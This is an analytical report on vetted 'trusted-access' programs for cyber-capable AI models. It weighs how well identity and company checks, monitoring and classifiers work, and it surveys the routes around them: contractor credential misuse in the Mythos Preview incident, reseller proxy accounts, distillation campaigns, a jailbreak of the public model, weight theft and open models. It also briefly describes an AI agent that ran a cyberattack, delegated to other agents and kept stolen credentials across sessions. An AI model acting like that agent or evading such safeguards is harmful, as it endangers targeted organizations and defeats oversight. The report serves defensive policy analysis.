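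Customers can choose separately whether to store data themselves, encrypt it with their own keys, and have it reviewed only by automated systems. Those that turn off human review by Anthropic lose some features, including batch processing, which runs many requests as one job.

EFS should catch more misuse than the older form of zero retention, which allowed checks only on single requests. Pogorelec cites an attack on roughly 50 organizations that Anthropic described in September. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A system that kept no record of earlier requests would have had little chance of connecting the requests.

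Anthropic let eligible organizations use Fable models for internal work with zero retention until they could move to EFS. On Bedrock, this arrangement lasts through December 31, 2026. Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse, but is less likely to notice misuse without stored conversations.

### When customers review themselves

If a thief is using a customer's account, the customer is a good reviewer. It wants to stop the thief, and it knows things that Anthropic does not, such as whether an employee was on holiday or a client had approved a test. The same is true when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions and breaks into one of the customer's databases. In these cases, EFS may work better than review by Anthropic's staff.

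Sending alerts to the customer works badly if the customer is the attacker. A front company that passed vetting would be alerted to its own attack and learn which behavior to change. A dishonest employee at an honest company has a similar advantage if they can see the alerts. This is a particular problem for the CVP because its approved users are largely security staff, and EFS alerts go to the security team. At a bank where traders use Claude, by contrast, the reviewers and the people they watch work in different departments. A company could reduce the problem by sending alerts about its security team to its auditors or lawyers.

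An honest company also has reasons to be lenient with itself, since admitting that an employee misused the model could embarrass it or end its access. Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentions no duty to report what a review finds. Banks also do their own monitoring for crime, but many countries legally require them to report suspicious transactions to the authorities. Anthropic could add a weaker duty by requiring CVP members to report the outcome of each alert without revealing the conversation.

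Under EFS, Anthropic also learns less from flagged conversations. Its staff could otherwise read them to discover new methods of attack and to correct a classifier that keeps flagging innocent conversations, but they now depend on customers to report these problems. Comparing activity across companies may also become harder when each company holds its own data, and Anthropic's original case for retention relied on finding attacks spread over many accounts.

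These losses are smaller for a large bank, which has its own auditors and government supervisors, than for a small, little-known security firm. Anthropic decides which organizations are eligible for EFS, so it can refuse those it would not trust to investigate themselves. But it also plans to let eligible CVP members use EFS, which would give them both relaxed safeguards and control over the human review.

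### No published figures on misuse by approved users

As of early December 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many approved users it has suspended or removed, or how much misuse it has detected among them. Pogorelec does not link the attack on 50 organizations to any trusted-access program. OpenAI removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of the fault in its verification process, not because of misuse.

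A count of removals would be hard to interpret alone. Ten removals in a year could mean that nearly all members are honest or that the monitoring misses most of those who are not. It would help to know how many alerts reviewers confirmed as misuse, and how often the developer learned of misuse from a victim or the police rather than its own monitoring. Under EFS, Anthropic would need its customers' help to count the confirmed alerts.

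## How well vetting keeps out malicious applicants

Nobody outside Anthropic and OpenAI knows how often their vetting admits someone who means harm. As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published an error rate, an outside audit, or a test in which people applied under false pretenses. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, an Anthropic help page from July 2026, says the company expects to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It doesn't say how often, or whether the company also expects to approve some applications incorrectly.

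Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes running into the safeguards in April and getting into Anthropic's CVP within days. Applicants' own accounts like this one do not help much in judging how well vetting works, because someone who had lied to get in would have no reason to write about it.

A developer could measure how often its vetting wrongly admits applicants by hiring testers to apply with invented companies and forged papers. The test would have to be fairly large, because even if the developer rejected all of 20 false applications, the true admission rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 false applications, all rejected.

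Researchers have run tests of this kind on firms that sell shell companies, bank accounts and synthetic DNA, and the US government has tested software that checks IDs remotely. These results are the best available evidence, though none comes from an AI developer.

### The arithmetic of rare attackers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a program and 20 of them are malicious. Vetting rejects 80% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the honest ones. The program admits 4 malicious applicants and 8,982 honest ones. Of the 1,014 people it rejects, only 16 are malicious.

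The check reduced the share of malicious people from one in 500 among applicants to about one in 2,250 among those admitted. But more than 98% of the people it rejected were honest, because honest applicants far outnumbered malicious ones. A developer therefore shouldn't treat a rejection as evidence of malice, for instance by warning other developers about the applicant.

The results change with the assumptions:

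| Invented case | Malicious applicants admitted | Honest applicants admitted | People rejected | Malicious share of those rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 20 malicious, stops 80%, rejects 10% of honest | 4 | 8,982 | 1,014 | 1.6% |
| Stricter: stops 95%, rejects 30% of honest | 1 | 6,986 | 3,013 | 0.6% |
| Looser: stops 50%, rejects 5% of honest | 10 | 9,481 | 509 | 2.0% |
| More attackers: 200 malicious, original check | 40 | 8,820 | 1,140 | 14.0% |

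The stricter check keeps out three more attackers than the original and turns away 1,996 more honest people, or about 665 for each additional attacker. That might be worthwhile in biology, where one attacker could do enormous harm, but it is harder to justify in cybersecurity. OpenAI argues in its cybersecurity action plan that limiting models to very few approved partners is a mistake, because attackers will not wait and existing models already help them.

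In the case with 200 attackers, the same check lets in ten times as many of them as in the original case. Even a developer that knows its exact error rates can't tell how many malicious users it has unless it also knows how many malicious people applied.

Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which gives both attackers and honest applicants another chance. If each attempt by an attacker had an independent 20% chance of success, about 7 of the 20 would have access after two attempts and about 13 after five. A second attempt would also reduce the number of honest applicants wrongly rejected from 998 to about 100. In practice the attempts are not independent, because reviewers can compare a new application with the old one, and an honest freelancer who lacks a certificate will probably still lack it a week later.

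### Adding a second layer

Now suppose the developer also monitors its users and catches half of the malicious ones who get in. Vetting misses 20% of attackers and monitoring misses 50% of those, so together they miss 10%, or two of the original 20.

This is correct only if monitoring works as well against people who fooled the vetting as against attackers in general, and there is good reason to doubt that. Suppose 16 of the 20 attackers are careless and 4 are skilled. Vetting stops all the careless ones and none of the skilled ones, which is the same 80% as before. Monitoring might catch half of all attackers when tested on a mixed group, but only because it catches careless ones. After this vetting, it would catch nobody, and all 4 skilled attackers would remain.

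Vetting and monitoring are most likely to fail together when both rely on the applicant's own explanation. An attacker who has convinced the reviewer that they are a penetration tester has already given an innocent reason for writing exploits. Monitoring adds more when it uses evidence that was not in the application, such as a login from an unexpected country or an attack on a company that never hired the supposed tester.

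Monitoring also produces false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the honest members in the original example, investigators would have to look into about 90 innocent people along with the 2 attackers. And monitoring catches people only after they have started using the model, by which time they may have done some harm.

### Tests of company formation and banking

The largest tests of customer checks come from finance. A shell company has no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts, which makes it useful for hiding who controls money. International rules require that authorities be able to find the real owner, which in practice depends on whether the agents who set up companies ask their customers for proof of identity.

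In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents who set up companies check their customers' identities. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they emailed 7,466 inquiries to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the customer would have to provide. They assigned the messages at random. Some came from supposed residents of low-risk countries such as Norway, while others contained obvious signs of corruption or terrorist financing.

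Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identification at all. In the international sample, a customer would have had to approach about 12 agents, on average, to be offered an anonymous company.

Agents reacted to the terrorism profile mostly by not answering. They ignored 58% of those messages, compared with 45% of the low-risk ones, and offered a company without any ID in 5.4% of cases instead of 8.7%. They also asked for certified documents less often, in response to 15.3% of messages instead of 18.9%. Reminding agents of the rules, or of the penalties for breaking them, did not make them more likely to comply. When the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality, agents asked for certified documents in response to only 14.2% of messages.

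The researchers repeated the experiment about ten years later, after many countries had tightened their rules. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 10% of inquiries produced an offer without ID, up from 8.7%. The two groups of agents differed, so the increase may not be real, but there was no sign of improvement.

In a related experiment, researchers set up 12 shell companies and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries to open accounts for them (ICIJ, *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions*, 2021). Signs of terrorist financing led to more refusals, but overall the customer's risk made almost no difference to whether a bank would offer an account. About a third of the replies that requested documents did not specify that these had to identify the real owner. *Banking bad?* (Findley,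 Nielson and Sharman, 2024) suggests that banks follow habits and standard procedures instead of weighing each customer's risk. Banks were equally indifferent to how much money the customer would bring, which counts against the simpler explanation of greed.

These failure rates do not carry over to AI programs, because the experiments measured whether firms asked for identification, and Anthropic and OpenAI always ask. But the experiments also found that an attacker can easily get a registered company with a hidden owner, and that does carry over. A genuine registration number may therefore belong to a company that exists only to apply for access. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) raises the same problem with checking that a customer's line of business matches its declared use of computing power. It still recommends the check as one layer of enforcement, but not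 as the main safeguard against the most determined adversaries.

Company agents in several countries that regulate them had near-perfect records of asking for documents. Findley and colleagues take this as evidence that vetting works when agents need a license, have a legal duty to identify customers, and face audits and penalties. In the United States, which did not license its agents, 41.5% of those who replied in the main US sample asked for no documents. AI developers' vetting has so far been more like the American arrangement, since the companies write the rules and check their own compliance. But they have a stronger motive than company agents to vet well, because an attack using their model could embarrass them and bring regulation.

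### Tests of DNA orders

A test of companies that make DNA to order had a worse result. Esvelt's *It shouldn't be easy to buy synthetic DNA fragments* describes how an MIT laboratory placed orders for DNA from the 1918 influenza virus to see whether the companies would stop the orders. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish Flu killed 50 million people* (2024) reports that 36 of 38 companies shipped the material, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium. Only one company recognized a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval.

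The customer should have aroused suspicion, because the orders were in the name of an organization that does no laboratory experiments and the delivery address was an office with no laboratory. But this was an imperfect test of customer checks, because nobody may have looked at the address on orders that the companies' software did not flag. An AI developer reviews every applicant to its trusted-access tiers, so it should notice an unlikely customer more often.

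A planned test could separate the two kinds of failure. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the engineering biology research consortium EBRC, describes a project in which a team would invent sequences and customer profiles and submit them through DNA synthesis companies' normal ordering systems. EBRC would design the project with the companies and law enforcement. AI developers could use this method to send the same request from a convincing customer and a dubious one, and see how much of the protection comes from vetting and how much from the model's safeguards.

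In biology, even weak customer checks may be better than the alternatives. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues for know-your-customer checks on users of biological AI tools because content filters work so badly for these tools. Nobody can reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a filter that compares designs with known threats will miss new kinds of threat. If that is right, a check that admits one attacker in five could still stop people whom the filter would miss. This supports using both, but does not show that the check is good enough to justify removing a filter.

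### Forged documents and faces

Remote identity checks usually test whether the ID is genuine, whether the selfie matches the photo on it, and whether the selfie shows a live person instead of a mask or a screen. The US Department of Homeland Security tested commercial systems for all three in its Remote Identity Validation Rally.

Checking the ID was the weakest part. The department tested seven systems on genuine IDs and on fakes supplied through its investigators' laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five of the seven accepted too many fakes to meet the department's threshold. One accepted 13.8% of the fakes while rejecting only 0.6% of genuine IDs. Another rejected more than 97% of genuine IDs and still accepted over 10% of the fakes, so a system that rejects many genuine applicants is not necessarily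 secure.

The best system did far better. Its maker, Microblink, says it accepted 0.88% of the fakes and rejected 3.15% of the genuine documents, compared with the department's threshold of 10% for both errors. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that the tests ran from July 2025 to January 2026 and used more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states. Applicants to AI programs also submit foreign passports and ID cards, and these systems might do better or worse on those.

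Face matching was more reliable. Ten of 16 systems met all the department's thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. But an impostor can look for a victim of the same sex and a similar age and background, and on the median system this made a false match 11 times as likely. Only seven systems handled such impostors acceptably. The best systems made very few mistakes even then. One company, Shufti, reports 50 false matches in 250,000 attempts.

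Results for detecting fake faces varied most. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers 12 systems that analyze a selfie without further action from the user and six that require some action. Only one of the 12 met the threshold for stopping attacks, and it let through 1.7% of them. One of the six let through none, but it also rejected about 6% of real people.

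Most frauds face only some of the checks, so multiplying these error rates together would be misleading. An attacker who puts their own photo on a forged ID will pass the face-match and liveness checks, because the selfie matches the ID and shows a live person. Only the document check, the weakest of the three, can catch this fraud, unless the service also compares the details with government records. When the ID is stolen, the document is genuine, so the face checks have to catch the thief. If an attacker pays another person to apply with that person's own passport and face, the application passes all three checks.

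AI has made forgery easier. *FantasyID* (2025), which introduces a set of sample ID cards for testing forgery detectors, warns that image tools can now produce a realistic fake within minutes. An attacker may also be able to feed the image directly into the verification software, bypassing the camera. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (2026) cites an analysis by Singapore's financial regulator, which found that deepfakes had already caused losses at financial institutions and that criminals can use synthetic faces and forged documents when opening accounts.

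The department did not name the systems in its results. Some vendors have since identified themselves, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published error rates for the identity checks it uses. The best system would almost certainly reject a user's false document, but several of the others would accept one often enough to make repeated attempts worthwhile.

### Workers hired under false identities

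For several years North Korea has placed programmers in remote jobs at Western companies to earn money for its government. The programmers apply under other people's names, often those of Americans. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. She kept the employers' laptops at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States.

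KnowBe4, a company that trains other companies' staff to recognize fraud, disclosed in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean programmer after four video interviews and a background check. The check found nothing wrong because the programmer had used a real American's identity. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when its security software detected malware being loaded on the programmer's new laptop.

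KnowBe4 saw more of this person than Anthropic or OpenAI would normally see of an applicant. Four video interviews are a more demanding check than a photo ID and a selfie, though an interviewer may be worse than software at comparing faces. The background check came out clean because the identity was stolen, but the alarm still worked because it detected malware, which a stolen identity does not hide.

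The technology for this kind of deception keeps improving. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes people in deceptive employment schemes who researched tools for manipulating live video, which OpenAI thought might get them past some identity checks. Cloudflare's *Defeating the deepfake* blames hiring and onboarding systems, most of which verify devices and login credentials but not the person using them. Cloudflare was announcing a product to address this, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but the court cases support its account.

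Nobody can calculate a false-admission rate from these cases, because they include only the failures that someone discovered. There is no count of the North Koreans whom employers turned down or have still not noticed. The cases do show that a well-organized group can pass ordinary hiring checks hundreds of times. This matters for trusted-access tiers because someone hired under a false identity at an approved security firm could get access without facing the developer's own check.

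### Which adversaries the checks stop

The 80% in the invented example is an average over very different people, and the evidence suggests that how well vetting works varies greatly with the attacker's resources.

An opportunist acts alone and without preparation. This might be a teenager who wants to break into a school's network or an employee angry at a former boss. Having to show a passport and describe a security job probably deters most of them from applying, and many of the others would struggle to invent a believable job. Some will get through, especially at the lowest tiers, where an individual with a genuine ID needs no certificate, but whatever they do will be linked to their real name.

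Organized criminals can buy the companies and identities they need to pass vetting. *Global Shell Games* shows how cheaply they can get a company, and *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes identity brokers who create false credentials for AI accounts. Vetting mainly delays such groups and adds to their costs. At the lowest tier, the delay may be only days. It is longer where a developer requires a company with a history, certified staff and work for real clients, because these take time to acquire or have to come from someone who already has them. A group that spends a year building a convincing firm also has something to lose if the developer closes its account.

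A state intelligence service can issue real passports in false names and create a front company with an office, qualified employees, honest customers and several years of good work. Nothing on an evidence list would distinguish such a company from a legitimate one, so the check will at most delay a service that is in a hurry, and will miss one that takes the time to prepare. The most plausible remedy is help from another government, which Anthropic already has for its highest CVP tier, because intelligence agencies may know things about the company that a developer cannot find out. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which proposes giving defenders earlier or better access to AI than attackers, suggests confining the riskiest models to secured terminals in controlled facilities. A front company could still gain access, but its staff would have to use the model where others can watch them.

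An insider with a clean record is the hardest case for vetting, because everything in the application is true. They may have planned the misuse from the start, or turned to it later because of debt, a grievance or blackmail. Nisos, a company that investigates insider risks, points out that one-time screening cannot account for pressures that arise after hiring. INSA (2026), an association for the US intelligence and security industry, notes that many IT, finance and administrative staff at private companies have privileged network access without the vetting that employees with security clearances receive.

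*Asymmetry by Design* suggests two partial solutions to the insider problem. Developers could require users to renew their approval regularly, or grant access only for one task, such as finding and fixing the flaws in a particular program. Renewal would help if someone's circumstances had visibly changed. Single-task access limits what an insider can do even when nobody has noticed a change. Both would burden honest security teams, whose work rarely consists of one task with a clear end.

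The people most likely to get through are also the most capable, so counting the attackers stopped can make a check look better than it is. Suppose 16 opportunists would each cause one unit of damage and 4 professionals would each cause 50. A check that stopped all the opportunists and none of the professionals would stop 80% of the attackers but prevent only about 7% of the damage. However, professionals may gain less from the model than opportunists, because they can already do much of the work themselves. The relevant figure is the damage the model adds, which nobody has measured for either group.

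### Whether the checks are only a formality

Some of the harshest critics of know-your-customer checks have been leaders of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international rules against money laundering. Findley and colleagues quote Marcus Pleyer, then its president, as saying in 2021 that most banks and supervisors take "a basic tick-box approach", in which they check that forms are complete but neglect the real risks. Two years earlier, its executive secretary, David Lewis, spoke of a "100% failure rate" in the preventive measures expected of banks. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline* predicts that such checks will fail for AI models too, because criminals have spent years learning to get past the ones at banks.

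Defenders of the checks can accept most of this, because they need only show that the checks make misuse more expensive, limit its scale, or help investigators identify the culprits.

How much a refusal hinders a malicious applicant depends on how many other sellers there are. A money launderer refused by one company-formation agent is barely hindered, because there are thousands of others to ask and about one inquiry in 12 succeeds. Only a few developers offer the most capable AI models, so an attacker rejected by both Anthropic and OpenAI has few others to try. The same quality of check is therefore more useful in AI than in company formation, unless rejected applicants can keep returning with new identities or get an equally capable model from someone who doesn't check.

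Checks also limit how many accounts a criminal can open. Without them, a criminal can replace a closed account in minutes or run hundreds at once. Checks require another identity for each new account and, at the higher tiers, another plausible company. But the North Korean schemes obtained hundreds of jobs despite this obstacle, and an attacker with AI agents may need only one account to attack many targets.

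Attribution works best against people who used their real names, such as opportunists and insiders. A stolen identity first leads investigators to its victim, and a shell company may lead them to a hired director who knows nothing. Even then, the check can leave a trail. The North Korean workers needed someone in the United States to receive their laptops, and prosecutors could reach that person but not the workers. An AI program that requires a local company, a live face or a physical security key similarly forces a foreign group to involve more people, any of whom might make a mistake or talk.

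The criticism that vetting is a formality is therefore strongest when the lowest tiers check only identity and the applicant is a criminal group that buys identities anyway. It is weaker where reviewers look for a public record of work that would take years to fake. *Global Shell Games* found that reminding agents of the rules had no effect on what they did, which is a reason not to judge vetting by its written rules. Anthropic's detailed list of evidence shows what reviewers should ask for, but only a test could show how carefully they check it. Such a test would still miss one of the main benefits of vetting, which is that it deters some people from applying. Those people leave no record, and a tester working with the developer's permission has no reason to fear arrest.

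## How people get the capabilities without being vetted

Attackers can get a restricted model's capabilities without going through vetting. They can share an approved user's access, buy access from a reseller, train their own model on a stronger model's answers, jailbreak the public version, or wait until someone publishes an equally capable model. Stricter vetting of applicants would do little to prevent most of these.

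### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave it to about 50 organizations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since launch day. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source who feared reprisal. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

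The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) describes the forum as a Discord channel whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. According to the anonymous account, one member worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials. They guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, with help from data stolen from Mercor, an AI recruiting and training company.

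The group reportedly avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not notice them. Tech Brew (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they were "building simple websites". They also claimed to have access to other unreleased Anthropic models. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that the group could still use Mythos when the story appeared.

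At the time, Anthropic confirmed to CBS News only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment, a system that an outside company uses to work on Anthropic's models. It said it had found no breach beyond that environment (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It did not confirm who the users were or what they had done.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic received an outside tip in April and found that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key and then used models outside their assigned work. The key gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed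 the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken the model's weights or reached customer data. These findings seem to come from the Risk Report that Anthropic published on August 14.

This is very probably the same incident as the Discord group's, though The Next Web does not connect the contractors to the group. The model, month and vendor route all match, and the two weeks match the time between the launch and Bloomberg's story. If so, Anthropic has confirmed that the group got in through contractors and that the access has ended, but not that the users kept to harmless tasks. The key worked for several models, which fits the claim about other unreleased ones but doesn't prove it. The accounts also differ on whether the group used a contractor's own credentials or a key that contractors obtained through a flaw, though both could be true.

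None of this involved a failure to vet Glasswing's members. The contractors were close to the model because they helped develop it, so a list of approved customers leaves out many of the people who can reach a restricted model. Large member organizations add more such people. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that a leak "was bound to happen".

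The Risk Report also disclosed a much larger gap. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 vendor workers used Anthropic's models without the biological classifiers, in roughly 133 million exchanges. The vendors had vetted these workers, but Anthropic acknowledged that someone who meant harm could probably have got a job at a vendor. The setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped Anthropic from recording what they would have flagged.

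Anthropic later had a model search the saved conversations. It marked 1,197 as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The obvious remedy is to give contractors the same checks and safeguards as customers, but a developer first has to notice that contractors need them. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, in February, had not counted these platforms as a source of risk.

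The White House suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). The suspicion is unconfirmed, and Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it might have gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the subject in their talks.

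### Resold and shared accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026) describes a commercial form of sharing, in which proxy services open large numbers of accounts and sell access through them. The customer sends a prompt to the service, which forwards it to Claude from one of its accounts, so Anthropic sees the service's account but not the customer. One such network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned an account, the service replaced it. Some of the demand comes from China, where Anthropic does not sell Claude.

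Most of these accounts probably offer only the general-access tier, since vetted accounts are harder to get in bulk. But Anthropic listed security research programs, educational accounts and startup programs among the pathways that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It has since strengthened verification for all three. It did not say whether any of the fraudulent accounts had relaxed safeguards, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a count of resold trusted-access accounts.

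Login rules and short-lived keys make an account harder to share. Developers can also look for accounts that behave alike. Anthropic found groups of accounts that used the same payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. It gives technical indicators to other AI developers and cloud companies, because a reseller that loses its accounts with one company can open new ones with another.

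These methods work much better against a reseller with thousands of accounts than against one approved user who lends a login to a friend. If the friend does similar work at similar hours, the developer has almost nothing to detect. Repeating the live selfie check from time to time would catch some of this sharing, but it would also inconvenience users who follow the rules.

### Distillation

Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can distill a stronger model without permission by sending it huge numbers of prompts about a particular skill and training its own model on the answers.

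In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The companies mainly wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, programming and using software tools. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which is valuable for training a model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

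In a later, larger case, Anthropic wrote a letter accusing operators affiliated with Alibaba of conducting more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5, 2026 (Reuters report in The Standard, 2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might send, which helps explain why an AI developer has to look at many accounts together to notice such a campaign.

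Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it is accusing competitors and cites the February cases in support of limits on chip exports to China. It says it identified the three companies with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. Outsiders cannot check those records. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

The public version's classifiers give some protection against distillation, because a competitor can't collect exploits that Fable declines to write. But hacking depends heavily on general skill at programming and long tasks, which Fable offers to everyone. A competitor may therefore get part of a restricted capability from transcripts that no classifier had reason to block, and its model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic tested distillation by training base models on transcripts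 from its live service, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It then measured how much those models improved at programming, cyberattacks and biology.

Apart from detecting and banning accounts, Anthropic's main countermeasure is to make its models' outputs less useful for training copies. Users see a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. With Fable 5, a smaller model also paraphrases many of the remarks Fable writes between the steps of a task. In Anthropic's tests, these measures clearly reduced what the copies gained in programming and cyberattack skills, but the results in biology were mixed. Anthropic described the measures as "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

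Banning accounts works on its own only if it is extremely thorough. Anthropic counts a campaign as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts and they produce a real improvement in a high-risk skill. If Anthropic had blocked 99% of the traffic it attributed to Alibaba, 288,000 exchanges would still have got through. That might well have been enough, although the two figures are not directly comparable because one transcript can contain many exchanges.

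### Jailbreaks of the public version

Because Fable and Mythos have the same weights, jailbreaks of Fable limit what vetting can achieve. If a jailbreak takes an attacker a week and a convincing front company takes a year, stricter vetting that raises this to two years will not stop that attacker and will only make admission harder for honest applicants. The same applies to OpenAI's specialized models that, like GPT-5.5-Cyber, differ from the public model mainly in refusing less.

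A trusted-access account is more useful to an attacker than a typical jailbreak. The account works reliably, whereas a jailbreak may work on only some kinds of request, and the developer may soon fix the weakness it exploits. A developer can fully prevent the public from jailbreaking its stronger model only by keeping that model out of its public service, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

The best-known case is the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found in June 2026. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they used a series of prompts to get information about cyberattacks that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the bypass was narrow and not a full jailbreak, but David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the issue serious. After the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos, Anthropic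 switched both off for everyone, so vetted users of Mythos lost access because of a weakness in the public version.

Developers test for such weaknesses before release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Sol let through nearly five times as many. Both results are for the same set of tests, so they are good evidence that Astra resists known kinds of jailbreak much better.

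The 8.5% figure is weaker evidence about how often a determined attacker would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about even odds of at least one success after eight attempts. Real attempts are not independent, because a request that fails once will often fail again in another form, and a burst of failures may get the account flagged. OpenAI also presents the figure as a result of improving the model's own refusals, so classifiers and later monitoring might stop some requests that the model accepts.

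Anthropic has instead described its results by severity, stating that it had found no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. Severity reflects how much an attacker gains from a successful jailbreak, which a refusal rate does not measure. One jailbreak that unlocks every kind of request matters more than a hundred that each yield a paragraph of outdated advice. But the result depends on who rates the severity, and the dispute between Amodei and Sacks shows how widely two people can differ about the same jailbreak. OpenAI said in September that it was working with other companies on a common rating system.

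The testers' skill and time also limit both results. Tests can show that a developer has fixed known jailbreaks and made new ones harder to find, but not that none exists, since outsiders can keep trying for as long as the model is on sale and share what they find. Amazon found its jailbreak within days of Fable 5's release. Developers therefore keep looking for and fixing jailbreaks after launch. OpenAI reruns old jailbreaks against new models, searches for more with automated attackers, and has a team on call around the clock to deal with new ones.

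### Stolen weights

Someone who stole a model's weights could run it without safeguards, monitoring or any risk of being cut off. According to rud.is's summary of Anthropic's Risk Report, the company designs its protections to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with the most advanced attack methods. Anthropic says no frontier developer is currently secure against those attackers.

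Anthropic's countermeasures include requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems, which slows theft because the weight files are very large. Anthropic expects theft to become more attractive as it closes the other routes. A state that can no longer buy accounts or distill the model has more reason to steal it, so stricter vetting may push the most capable attackers toward theft, which would do the most damage.

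### Models that anyone can download

All of these routes stop mattering once people can download an equally capable model. Someone who runs an open-weight model has no account that the developer could close, and can remove the model's safeguards by training it further.

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still leave dangerous material out of the training data, as the Arc Institute did with Evo 2. Unlike a classifier, this can't be bypassed with a clever prompt, but someone with the weights can train the model on the missing material themselves. The method also works less well against hacking, which depends heavily on general programming skill that developers want their models to have.

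People disagree about how far behind the open models are. rud.is wrote in August that GLM 5.3, a freely available model, was as capable as Mythos 5, but gave this as an opinion without test results. Anthropic predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have models in Mythos Preview's class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. That would give defenders a lead of about 8 to 14 months, counted from Mythos Preview's launch in April. Defenders get a new lead each time a developer restricts a stronger model, so access tiers can remain useful even if no single model stays ahead for long.

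### Whether defenders can use the delay

Supporters of restricted access can argue that even though attackers will catch up, a delay of months is enough to repair a great deal of software. Early results from Project Glasswing support this. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in roughly the first month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

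Fixing flaws took much longer in open-source software, where volunteers often have to write the fixes. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to fix on average. If that average covers only flaws already fixed, it will rise as maintainers fix the harder ones.

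The count of fixes came early in the usual 90 days before disclosure, and Anthropic may have missed fixes that maintainers made without announcing them. But Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. More time with the model does not help a volunteer who has more reports than they can handle. Giving maintainers money and staff would probably do more to make the delay useful than admitting more people to search for flaws.

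Companies that own their code can patch it faster, and they don't always need the restricted model. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. The restricted model helps most with flaws that are too subtle for public models to find, which attackers are also least likely to find until they have a comparable model.

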